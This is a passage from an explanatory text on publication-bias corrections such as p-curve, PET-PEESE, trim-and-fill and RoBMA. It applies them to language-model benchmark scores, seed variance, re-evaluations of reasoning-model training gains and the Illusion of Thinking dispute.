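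Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced p-curve in 2014. The analyst discards the nonsignificant results and examines how the significant *p* values are distributed below 0.05. If there is no effect, they are spread evenly, so a fifth fall below 0.01. If the studies have 50% power, more than half do. The analyst then estimates the true effect that best fits the observed distribution. This avoids any guess about how many nonsignificant studies are missing, but it requires that all significant results were equally likely to be published, and it works best when the studies share one true effect. Researchers who rework an analysis until *p* falls just under 0.05 also distort the curve. Fitting the five significant tutoring studies by maximum likelihood gives a gain of 2.9 points, slightly more than the uncorrected average, because the method excludes the two studies with poor results.

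PET-PEESE, which Stanley and Doucouliagos developed, extends Egger's line to a standard error of zero. The intercept *b*₀ is the predicted result of an infinitely precise study, whose publication would not depend on luck. This is the precision-effect test (PET). If a real effect exists, however, large studies reach significance anyway and have little bias, while small ones have a lot. The true relation is then a curve, and a straight line corrects too much. PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error) therefore replaces *SE* with *SE*². Analysts use PEESE if the PET intercept is significantly above zero, and PET otherwise. For the tutoring data, the PET intercept is −0.6 with a standard error of 1.6, so analysts would use PET and the programme appears useless. PEESE would have given 1.4 points. Both methods assume that selection is the only reason effects grow with the standard error,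 and both need studies of widely different precision to estimate the slope.

| Method | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.8 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.1 |
| Selection model | 1.1 |
| p-curve, by maximum likelihood | 2.9 |
| PET | −0.6 |
| PEESE | 1.4 |

When methods disagree this much, a reviewer can choose the one that gives the preferred answer. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, propose fitting many selection models together with PET and PEESE, and weighting each by how well it predicts the published data. The results of their method, RoBMA, still depend on which models are included. They tried it on nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed in 2011 that people can sense future events. Under an earlier version, which assumed that researchers publish significant results in either direction, the data were 98 times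 as probable if the ability exists as if it does not. After Bartoš and colleagues added models in which researchers favour positive results, the ratio for the same experiments fell to 1.9, which is next to no evidence.

### Lopsided funnels with nothing missing

The funnel could look the same even if the seven tutoring studies were the only ones anyone ever ran. In the two smallest, the programme's inventor taught pupils one at a time, and in the largest, ordinary teachers used the programme with whole classes. One-to-one teaching may work better. That would explain the funnel's shape without any missing studies, but trim-and-fill would still add three that never took place.

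Small studies often differ from large ones in ways that can increase the effects they find. They may use stronger treatments, more careful measurement or people who are more likely to respond. Good planning also links small samples to large effects, because researchers recruit fewer people when they expect a larger effect. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, considers the problem worst where studies of a broad question vary in their methods and samples, since any of these differences may be correlated with sample size.

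The formula for the standard error can also make a funnel plot asymmetric, even when every study is published. Psychologists often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and the usual formula for the standard error of *d* contains *d* itself. With 20 people in each group, the standard error is 0.32 when *d* is 0 and 0.39 when *d* is 2. A study that overestimates the effect by chance therefore also looks less precise, so it moves down and to the right on the plot.

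Egger's test can also miss selection that did occur. In the earlier example of a method that adds either 2 points or nothing, every study had the same standard error, so the dots on a funnel plot would lie in one horizontal row. The test could not detect selection, however much it had inflated the published gains.

### How accurate the corrections are

Statisticians can check these tools by simulation. They set a true effect, generate studies, hide some of them by a known rule and compare each method's estimate with the true effect. Carter and colleagues did this for the main corrections in 2019 and found none that performed well in all conditions. They advised psychologists to report several methods and to say under which conditions each one fails. Their study was unusual because they were not introducing a method of their own, whereas many comparisons are run by a new method's inventors,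 who also choose the test conditions.

Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, tried to separate developing correction methods from testing them by running the methods on simulated data collected from four earlier studies. For almost every method, a significant corrected effect was weak evidence that an effect existed, because the methods reported significant effects nearly as often when there was no effect as when there was one. The exception was RoBMA, which Bartoš helped to develop, although other teams had designed the simulated data. A nonsignificant corrected effect was fairly good evidence that there was no effect. Among the uncorrected averages, the fixed-effect average was closer to the truth than the random-effects average because it puts less weight on small studies, which selection distorts most.

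Missing studies are also hard to detect, so a test that finds no sign of them is weak evidence that none are missing. Schimmack cites a 1996 simulation by Hedges and Vevea in which a selection model had less than a 25% chance of detecting extreme selection among 100 studies. Renkewitz and Keiner later found that some tests do well when no nonsignificant results are published, but that their power drops sharply when as few as 10% are. In Schimmack's own simulations, power stayed low even with 1,000 studies if true effects varied and the data violated the method's assumptions.

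Schimmack would rather estimate the amount of selection and give a range. If 100 studies have 50% power and half of the nonsignificant results stay hidden, readers see 50 significant results out of 75, a success rate of 67% instead of the true 50%. In a comparison of methods, confidence intervals from the usual selection models contained the true amount of selection only about half the time. Intervals from z-curve, which estimates the true success rate from the distribution of the significant *z* scores, were as reliable as they should be. Schimmack is a co-author of z-curve, so that comparison has the weakness already mentioned.

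Most of these methods also treat every result as independent, but meta-analyses often take several effects from the same study. Bartoš, Maier and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*, cite a review in which 57% of 1,000 meta-analyses did so. In one of their examples, a meta-analysis of family therapy with 412 effects from 128 studies, a standard selection model that ignored the grouping of effects within studies found no significant sign of bias (*p* = 0.17). Yet the effects were significantly related to sample size, as they would be if small disappointing studies were missing. Bartoš and colleagues extend RoBMA to allow for such grouping, but their version assumes that researchers select individual results, so it is misspecified when whole studies go missing too.

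In a simulation, the statistician sets the rules for which studies go missing, and real studies may not follow those rules. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues point out that selection models therefore look better in simulations than on real data. A harder test is to compare meta-analyses with large replications whose organisers set the plan in advance and publish the results whatever they are. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, found 17 topics in psychology that had both. The meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large as the replications on average, and the difference was significant for 12 of the 17 topics. The version they published in 2020 covers 15 topics and reports the same threefold gap. They also tried several corrections for publication bias and concluded that these don't work well enough,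 because the corrected effects were still considerably larger than those in the replications.

That conclusion assumes that publication bias caused the gap. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with a worst-case analysis in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. They dropped every significant result in the expected direction and averaged the rest, reasoning that a preference for significant results cannot explain why the remaining studies were published. (For the tutoring data, this leaves studies A and C, and a gain of 0.8 points.) Across 13 of the meta-analyses, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations. In 8 of the 13, the worst-case estimate was still larger than the replication's.

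Selection by significance therefore cannot account for the whole gap. Other forms of selection still might, since the worst case assumes that researchers don't also prefer the larger of their nonsignificant estimates. Lewis and colleagues suspect that part of the gap reflects a real difference in effects, because a replication across many laboratories uses the same materials everywhere, while the original researchers fit theirs to the people they study. Two of them had seen such details matter in one experiment, on how people learn categories. Their first replication found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, against 1.49 in the original. After they removed a handful of small differences in method, their last attempt found 0.71, still less than half of the original effect. Across the 15 topics, the published effects and the replications have a correlation of 0.72, so topics with larger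 published effects also tend to have larger effects in replications.

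## Funnel plots and trim-and-fill applied to reasoning scores

Funnel plots and trim-and-fill work best when many separate studies measure the same effect with different precision, and when the missing results are whole studies. Published scores for language models rarely meet these conditions, so the methods can miss a large bias or correct it in the wrong direction.

### Twenty papers on one benchmark

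Suppose twenty teams test equally good models on the same 30 questions. Each model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and each team runs the test ten times and reports its best score. Chance would produce a set of published scores roughly like this one:

| Correct answers out of 30 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

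The average is 19.2 correct answers, or 64%, and even the lowest score is above the true average of 15. All the scores have moved up together, so they are still nearly symmetrical around their own centre, and trim-and-fill checks only that symmetry. The ranks of the eight papers above the average add up to 97, compared with 105 for a balanced set, so L₀ is −0.8 and the procedure adds no papers on the left. If the analyst looks for missing papers on the right, L₀ is 0.8, which rounds to one. The procedure then adds an imaginary paper with a high score, which raises the average to 64.6%.

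The teams in this example left 180 runs unreported, but every team published a paper. The funnel plot has no gap for trim-and-fill to fill because leaving out those runs moved each paper's dot too far to the right instead of removing any dots.

Egger's test fails for a different reason. When every paper uses 30 questions, the usual standard error depends only on the score. It is 9.1 points for 16 correct answers and 7.7 points for 23. A regression would therefore find a very strong relationship between higher scores and smaller standard errors, simply because of the formula for the standard error. An analyst might mistake this for evidence that imprecise studies with high scores are missing. Analysts can avoid the problem by transforming the scores so that the standard error depends only on the number of questions. All twenty papers then have the same standard error, which leaves no slope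 to estimate.

Selection does leave one trace, a narrower spread of scores, because the best of ten runs varies less than a single run. The published scores have a standard deviation of between 5 and 6 points, while the formula predicts about 9. But unselected single runs can vary just as little when all the teams use the same questions, as in the earlier test with ten easy and ten impossible ones. Differences in ability between the models tested would also widen the spread, which could hide the trace.

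### Benchmarks of different sizes

A regression is more informative when papers use benchmarks of different sizes. The best of ten runs exceeds the true score by 1.54 standard errors on average, so the bias is larger on smaller benchmarks. The table gives the expected scores for four benchmarks, once with equal difficulty and once with the small benchmarks harder. The last row gives the score that a line fitted to the reported scores predicts at a standard error of zero, as in PET.

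| Questions | Equal difficulty: true score (%) | Equal difficulty: best of ten (%) | Small ones harder: true score (%) | Small ones harder: best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 64.0 | 30 | 42.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 57.7 | 40 | 47.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 53.4 | 50 | 53.4 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 51.7 | 55 | 56.7 |
| PET estimate | | 50.0 | | 59.0 |

With equal difficulty, PET recovers the true score exactly. The slope also shows how many runs the teams tried, because 1.54 is the value of κ for ten runs. Under the usual rule, however, analysts would use PEESE here because the PET intercept is far above zero, and PEESE would put the true score at 51.8%. That rule makes sense for treatment effects, where zero means the treatment does nothing, but it makes little sense for test scores, because almost any model gets more than 0% right.

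PET also assumes that teams try the same number of runs on every benchmark. A test of 30 questions takes less compute to repeat than one of 2,000, so teams may repeat it more often. If they do, the bias grows faster than the standard error, and PET tends to overcorrect.

If the small benchmarks are harder, PET corrects in the wrong direction. Every reported score is again too high, but PET's estimate of 59% is higher than any of the true or reported scores. This could easily happen with real benchmarks, because experts need longer to write hard questions. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, while the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, has 1,319. An analyst can reduce the problem by studying a method's gain over a baseline on the same questions, since hard questions lower both scores, but the gain may still depend on difficulty.

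### Shared questions and shared models

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is one of the few methods with enough published comparisons for a large meta-analysis. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with answering directly, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

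The main text of Sprague and colleagues' study has no test for publication bias. A funnel plot of their data would be hard to interpret because it would have about eleven dots per paper, many of them from the same model or the same questions. They averaged the results within each paper and category, which keeps a paper with many tables from dominating, but two papers that test the same model on the same benchmark are still not independent.

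Such overlap is common. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract 18,127 results for four leading models from 1,737 papers, and 69% of the results were for GPT-4. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 papers on systems that choose which model, or which part of a model, should handle a request. GSM8K appeared in 463 of them.

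Ignoring the overlap can make an average look far more certain than it is. If fifty papers each run the same model once on the earlier 30-question test, which has ten easy and ten impossible questions, the usual formula gives their average a standard error of 9.1/√50, or 1.3 points. As an estimate of how well the model handles questions of this kind, the average has a standard error of 7.5 points, because all fifty papers share the same error from the choice of questions.

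Multilevel methods solve only part of this problem. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, used the multilevel version of RoBMA to account for several effects from one study. The software cannot yet handle correlated sampling errors, which arise, for example, when two effects come from the same pupils. Grouping results by paper also would not account for a benchmark that fifty papers share, so the analyst would have to group them by benchmark and by model as well.

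### Missing standard errors

All these methods need a standard error for every result, and papers on language models often omit it. Mai and colleagues found that only 25% of the papers with empirical comparisons reported repeated runs, seeds or intervals for their main results. Settings are often missing too. In the data Park and colleagues collected, the prompting method was missing for 30% of results, and the number of worked examples in the prompt was missing for half.

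An analyst can estimate the standard error of a single score from the number of questions, but the standard error of a gain also depends on how many answers changed. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's score on 200 questions from 60% to 65%, which means ten more correct answers. If the prompt corrected ten answers and spoiled none, the gain has a standard error of 1.5 points and is clearly significant. If it corrected 40 and spoiled 30, the standard error is 4.2 points and the gain could easily be luck. The published scores are identical in both cases, so the analyst needs the results for each question to tell which one occurred.

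Selection models usually assume that the chance of publication jumps at the significance threshold, but a new method may only need to beat the previous best score to be published. An analyst could instead place the jump at a gain of zero over that score, though the model would still need standard errors.

Because the papers used different benchmarks, measures and baselines, Mai and colleagues counted how many reported an improvement rather than averaging effects. They judged funnel plots and tests for small-study effects inapplicable to these counts, because both need effect sizes, and compared places of publication instead. Of the papers from a named journal or conference, 78.8% reported better quality, compared with 73.5% of the preprints. After adjustment for year and type of system, the odds of reporting better quality were 1.33 times as high for the journal and conference papers (95%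 confidence interval 1.08 to 1.63). There was no such difference in claims of lower computing cost.

Park and colleagues made a similar comparison for chain-of-thought prompting and found no sign that peer review favours large gains. The average gain in mathematics was 14.6 points across all papers and 13.5 points in the peer-reviewed ones. The gain in peer-reviewed papers was also smaller in seven of eleven task categories.

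These comparisons can reveal a preference among editors and reviewers, but they miss results that nobody wrote up, which include most of the null results in the TESS archive. They also miss selection within papers. Mai and colleagues found 184 papers that showed results only for selected settings.

### Bias tests on examination scores

Medical and dental researchers have run the standard tests for publication bias on scores from professional examinations. In *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) combined 36 studies of 95 to 2,700 questions each and found an average score of 72%. Egger's test gave *p* = 0.75, which they took as evidence that there was no publication bias.

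But their average combines GPT-3.5, which scored 60%, with GPT-4, which scored 81%. One study gave both models the same 2,700 questions, and they scored 58% and 86%. These two results would sit near the top of a funnel plot, 28 points apart, where chance alone should separate them by only a point or so. With so much real variation, Egger's test could easily miss a bias of a few points in the smaller studies.

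*Large Language Models in Dental Licensing Examinations*, a review of 11 studies, ran Egger's test separately for each model, which removes variation between models. The *p* values were 0.094 for GPT-3.5, 0.953 for GPT-4 and 0.530 for Google's Bard. This left each test with a very small sample, and Bard had been tested on only three of the examinations. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes*, another review, warns that such tests have little power with fewer than ten studies.

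Trim-and-fill gave a stranger result on dental questions. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) combined 39 studies that used between 7 and 1,461 questions. Egger's test found no asymmetry (*p* = 0.56), but trim-and-fill added six studies and raised the average score from 63.7% to 65.4%. Taken literally, this means that researchers left six studies with high scores unpublished.

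It is unclear which results a researcher would want to hide, since a paper showing that ChatGPT failed a dental examination may be as publishable as one showing that it passed. When a question is contested, researchers may publish striking results on both sides and leave out the dull ones in between. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) describes the resulting funnel plot, in which small effects from small studies are missing from the middle. Such a plot can be symmetrical, in which case trim-and-fill would add no studies.

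The individual scores listed by Dashti and colleagues suggest a simpler cause of distorted funnels. In 14 of the studies, researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 10 to 160 questions they had written themselves, and its scores average about 70%. In 11 studies that used official examination questions, usually many more of them, its scores average about 52%. The researchers may have written easier questions or marked free-text answers more generously. Either would give small studies higher scores even if nobody hid a result, although selective reporting could have added to the gap.

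### A bias check on model designs

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, examined how design choices were related to benchmark scores in 92 open-weight models. They applied PET-PEESE because they worried that developers are more likely to release a new design when it does well, which would make unusual designs look better than they are.

For each of ten design options, such as a particular way of encoding word order, they compared models with and without it on six benchmarks, adjusting for size and amount of training data. They then regressed the six differences on their standard errors. The corrected advantages were modest, at 1.5 points for RoPE, a way of encoding word order, and 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.3) for GQA, a variant of the attention mechanism. Egger's test gave a *p* value below 0.05 for five of the ten options.

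Publication bias probably doesn't explain those five results. The six points in each regression are six benchmarks, all from the same collection of models. Liu and colleagues took scores from a public leaderboard and tested the remaining models themselves in the same way, so developers had little chance to hide a poor score on one benchmark. The slope may instead mean that a design helps more on some tasks than on others.

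Models that developers trained but never released are the larger concern, and they would be missing from all six benchmarks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such designs are "inherently unobservable" and check only for noisy estimates among the results they could see. Their modest corrected effects are therefore no evidence that unreleased models would have changed the results.

### Where the tests fit better

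Studies of people who use language models come closer to the conditions these tests were designed for. Each study usually recruits its own participants, sample sizes differ, and the authors report an effect with a standard error. Four recent reviews of such studies used both Egger's test and trim-and-fill. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers people learning to program, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers attempts to change people's minds. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) covers three kinds of educational outcome. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates itself as new experiments on people working with AI appear.

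| Outcome | Egger's test (*p*) | Studies added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to program | 0.585 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 0.018 | 0 |
| Students: qualification (knowledge and skills) | < 0.001 | 0 |
| Students: socialisation | 0.804 | 0 |
| Students: subjectification (personal independence) | 0.002 | 0 |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | < 0.001 | 0 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.098 | 0 |

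Trim-and-fill added no studies for any of the seven outcomes, although Egger's test found significant asymmetry for four of them. One reason is that trim-and-fill uses only the ranks of the studies. In the persuasion review, the funnel looked mostly symmetrical apart from one small study of personalised arguments, which found a very large effect. A single study like that can tilt a regression line, but trim-and-fill counts it only as the highest rank. Adding no studies is therefore weak evidence that none are missing. The review of students relied on this result, together with fail-safe numbers of 4,583 and 872, to conclude that the asymmetry did not threaten its main findings. The fail-safe numbers have the weakness described earlier, since they assume that the effects in hidden studies average zero.

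Comparisons of people with and without AI give the best reason to take Egger's test seriously. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis, found an asymmetrical funnel when it compared a person using AI with the same person alone, but a symmetrical one when the comparison was with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The paper suggested that many researchers and journals care mainly about whether AI helps people. *AutoAnalysis* finds the same pattern in its larger, continually updated collection. Selective reporting should most distort the outcome that researchers care about, so the asymmetry probably reflects some real selection, although small experiments might also have used tasks on which AI helps more.

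Reasoning research could meet the same conditions if many teams tested one method against one baseline. Each team would need its own new questions, and the number of questions would have to vary between teams for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The teams would also have to test similar models and publish their results for every question. If teams had then picked their best runs, the reported gains would rise with the standard error, and a regression could detect this.

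Running the comparisons again and reporting all of them may be easier. Sprague and colleagues did this for chain-of-thought prompting, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, and released the prompts and outputs. As in the published papers, large gains appeared mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning, so selective publication cannot be the only reason for that pattern. The experiment does not show how much the published papers overstate the average gain, because those papers used different models and questions.

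## What repeated runs and changed prompts show

Researchers can measure how much a team could have gained by picking its best run. They run the same models again, vary the seed, the prompt or the settings, and report every result. These results cannot show that any particular team picked its best run, because an honest team and a selective one can publish the same number.

### Twenty seeds on the same questions

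Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open models 20 times on each of three sets of mathematics questions, changing only the seed. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 2.5 points on AMC 2023, another school competition, which has 40. In their later results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 6 points, and none exceeds 8.9. The 15 points mentioned earlier are therefore too large to be a standard deviation and probably describe the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

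Settings also changed the scores. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average by up to 15 points, and varying top-p, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, although chance alone would typically spread five such averages over about 4 points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that evaluators make free choices like these at every stage of a test, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

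Larger models vary too. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes running several models 50 times each on AIME 2025, which also has 30 questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged 51.5%, and the report puts its range at 30% to 70%. That range comes from a smoothed curve, which widens it. With the reported standard deviation of 5.8 points, 50 runs would usually fall between about 38% and 65%. Even so, a team could have published a score more than ten points above the average without altering any answers. Two five-run averages could still differ by 5 to 10 points.

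### Which training gains survived

In early 2025 many teams announced that a short round of extra training had made a small model better at mathematics. Most used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, here mostly written by a larger model. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated 23 of these models under the same rules, using suitable settings for each model and ten random seeds on the small tests. The table gives some of the gains they found, in points over each team's starting model.

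| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS1 | Reinforcement | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS2 | Reinforcement | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | STILL-3 | Reinforcement | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | FastCuRL | Reinforcement | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | 8.3 | 8.0 |
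| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Oat-Zero | Reinforcement | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | LIMR | Reinforcement | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | s1.1 | Fine-tuning | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker | Fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.7 |

The gains have standard errors of roughly 1.5 to 3 points, counting only the random variation from rerunning the same questions. The OpenRS team had reported improvements of 10–15%, but these almost entirely disappeared. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both tests, as did the large gains from supervised fine-tuning.

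Hochlehnert and colleagues are sometimes too harsh. To illustrate their case, they show that the new models' average scores lie within the range of single runs of the starting model. But an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so it can lie inside that range and still reflect a real improvement. They conclude that STILL-3 brought no significant gain, yet its 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors. The better reason to doubt the improvement is that most of it disappeared on the 2025 questions.

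LIMR and Oat-Zero show the same pattern more strongly. A model may happen to suit the 2024 questions, and rerunning it with new seeds cannot remove that luck. A team benefits from this luck if it tries several training recipes and keeps the one with the best AIME 2024 score. Leaked questions would produce the same pattern, since the 2024 test had been public for longer.

Choosing the saved version of a model that scores best on a test does not necessarily inflate its gain on that test much. Abdin and colleagues disclose that they trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus by reinforcement learning and kept the saved version with the best AIME 2024 score. It beat the model they started from by 6.7 points on that test and by 14.9 points on AIME 2025, which they did not use to choose it.

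A reported gain can disappear on retesting even if the team did not pick a lucky run. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that the OpenRS team averaged its score over 32 answers to each question, which would reduce the luck of sampling to about one point. An error of ten points must then have had another source, such as testing the starting model under worse conditions or choosing among several trained versions. Rerunning the finished model cannot show which source was responsible. Hochlehnert and colleagues also did not repeat the training, so their reruns don't measure the effect of luck in training. If a team trains five copies of a model and releases the best, an outsider can confirm that model's score even though it overstates how well the training method works.

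In one case the re-evaluation did find selective reporting. OpenThinker2 scored 22 points higher than OpenThinker on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it did worse on benchmarks missing from its announcement. On one of these, OlympiadBench, it scored 46.9%, against 55.6% for the older model. The size of an improvement also depends on how it is measured. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led the model it was trained from by 9.0 points when each had one attempt at a question, but by only 0.2 points when each had ten.

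### One question, many configurations

One experiment shows how the same training method can lead to opposite conclusions. In on-policy self-distillation, a model (the student) learns to imitate a copy of itself (the teacher) that has seen the solution. Published results ranged from modest gains to collapse. To find out why, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, used three Qwen3 models that can answer with or without long written reasoning, and set this mode separately for the student and the teacher. They then tested the students, with reasoning switched on, on four sets of competition questions.

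| Pupil's mode in training | Teacher's mode | Average score before (%) | Average score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | With reasoning | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| With reasoning | With reasoning | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| With reasoning | Without reasoning | 53.5 | 36.6 |

A paper could make the method look helpful by reporting only the first row, or harmful by reporting only the last. Seeing solutions contributed little even to the gain, since pupils reached 55.4% with teachers that had not seen them. Li and colleagues used one training seed by default, so the differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance, but the 17-point drop is too large for that.

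Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, mapped the possible versions of one experiment on anchoring. Anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number, is among the best-replicated findings about human judgement. Vaccaro tested nine models with three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. These choices make 2,430 specifications, each of which a researcher could defend. On the usual index, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

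The width of that range overstates the problem in one respect. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between models and between questions, and a paper normally names the ones it used. But the reader cannot see which others the researcher tried. Vaccaro gives the example of a paper that finds anchoring in three models from different companies. The finding seems robust, but the researcher could have tested nine models and reported only three. Vaccaro uses the simulation to argue for preregistration, but calls it illustrative and takes no position on whether models really show anchoring.

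Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by political position, and then test hypotheses on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a false conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

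Even when the researcher had no intent to mislead, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest models for about half. In most of these errors, the analysis missed a real effect. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. Among hypotheses with no true effect, some combination of model and prompt produced a significant result in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a true effect, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

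Those last figures are less surprising than they look, because 18 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 60% of the time, even with a single prompt. They describe what a determined researcher could do, while the 31% applies to one who picks a reasonable configuration at random. Baumann and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. No style of prompt was reliably safer than another, so a more careful prompt is poor protection. Manipulation is still easy, because a change of wording can tip a result close to the significance threshold, and the error rate for such results approached 70%. Using only 100 human labels and no model gave a false-alarm rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

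### Selecting for failure

Authors can also choose the configurations in which models do badly. If a team runs the 30-question test ten times, with only chance differences between runs, and reports the worst, its score will be about 14 points too low, just as reporting the best would make it about 14 points too high. Careless testing can also lower scores, even when nobody selects among the results. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores fell when a limit on output cut the reasoning short, or when the prompt left out the chat format that a model expects. Such low scores can support a paper about the limits of AI, or make a new method look better by comparison.

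The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that newspapers covered widely. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded, on four puzzles at increasing sizes. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. With 25 attempts at each size, the models solved the small puzzles and began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their success rate fell to near zero soon after. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

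*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the model Claude Opus, identified a serious error in another of the puzzles. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but models were scored zero for failing to solve it. Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves test patience more than reasoning. When asked instead for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, several models succeeded with "very high accuracy".

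Lawsen's own evidence had faults. Lawsen does not report how many programs the models wrote, and concedes that there were too few for a firm result. As Shojaee and colleagues noted in response, solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are also standard programming exercises, so a model may remember one. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply had overestimated how much text the models needed to write. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to write out the solution for 12 disks, and the models failed well before that.

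Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, but they kept their conclusion. They pointed out that most models already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the eight-disk tower, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, an independent team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both puzzles on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts per setting. They used only river puzzles that have a solution. The model solved these with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so a puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. Reporting only the 100-pair results would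 have made the model look better than it was. On the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed from about eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

The Tower of Hanoi failures were therefore real for those models, but their meaning is less clear. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reproduced the collapse and found that it fits a gradual build-up of small random errors rather than a sudden failure of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's results agree with this. It solved eight disks in 18% of attempts. Nine disks take about twice as many moves, so if the risk of a mistake on each move stayed the same, it should solve them in 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%, of attempts, and Shojaee and colleagues did find a collapse at nine. But the risk cannot be the same at every size, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, while the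 models typically went wrong around move 40 of the eight-disk puzzle.

Later systems went further. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models failed at the fourth level of difficulty on the Tower of Hanoi, but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into small steps. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake, about as many as 20 disks require. That result depends on the harness as much as on the model, and a single success doesn't show how often the system fails. But it refutes any claim that no configuration of a language model can do such a task.

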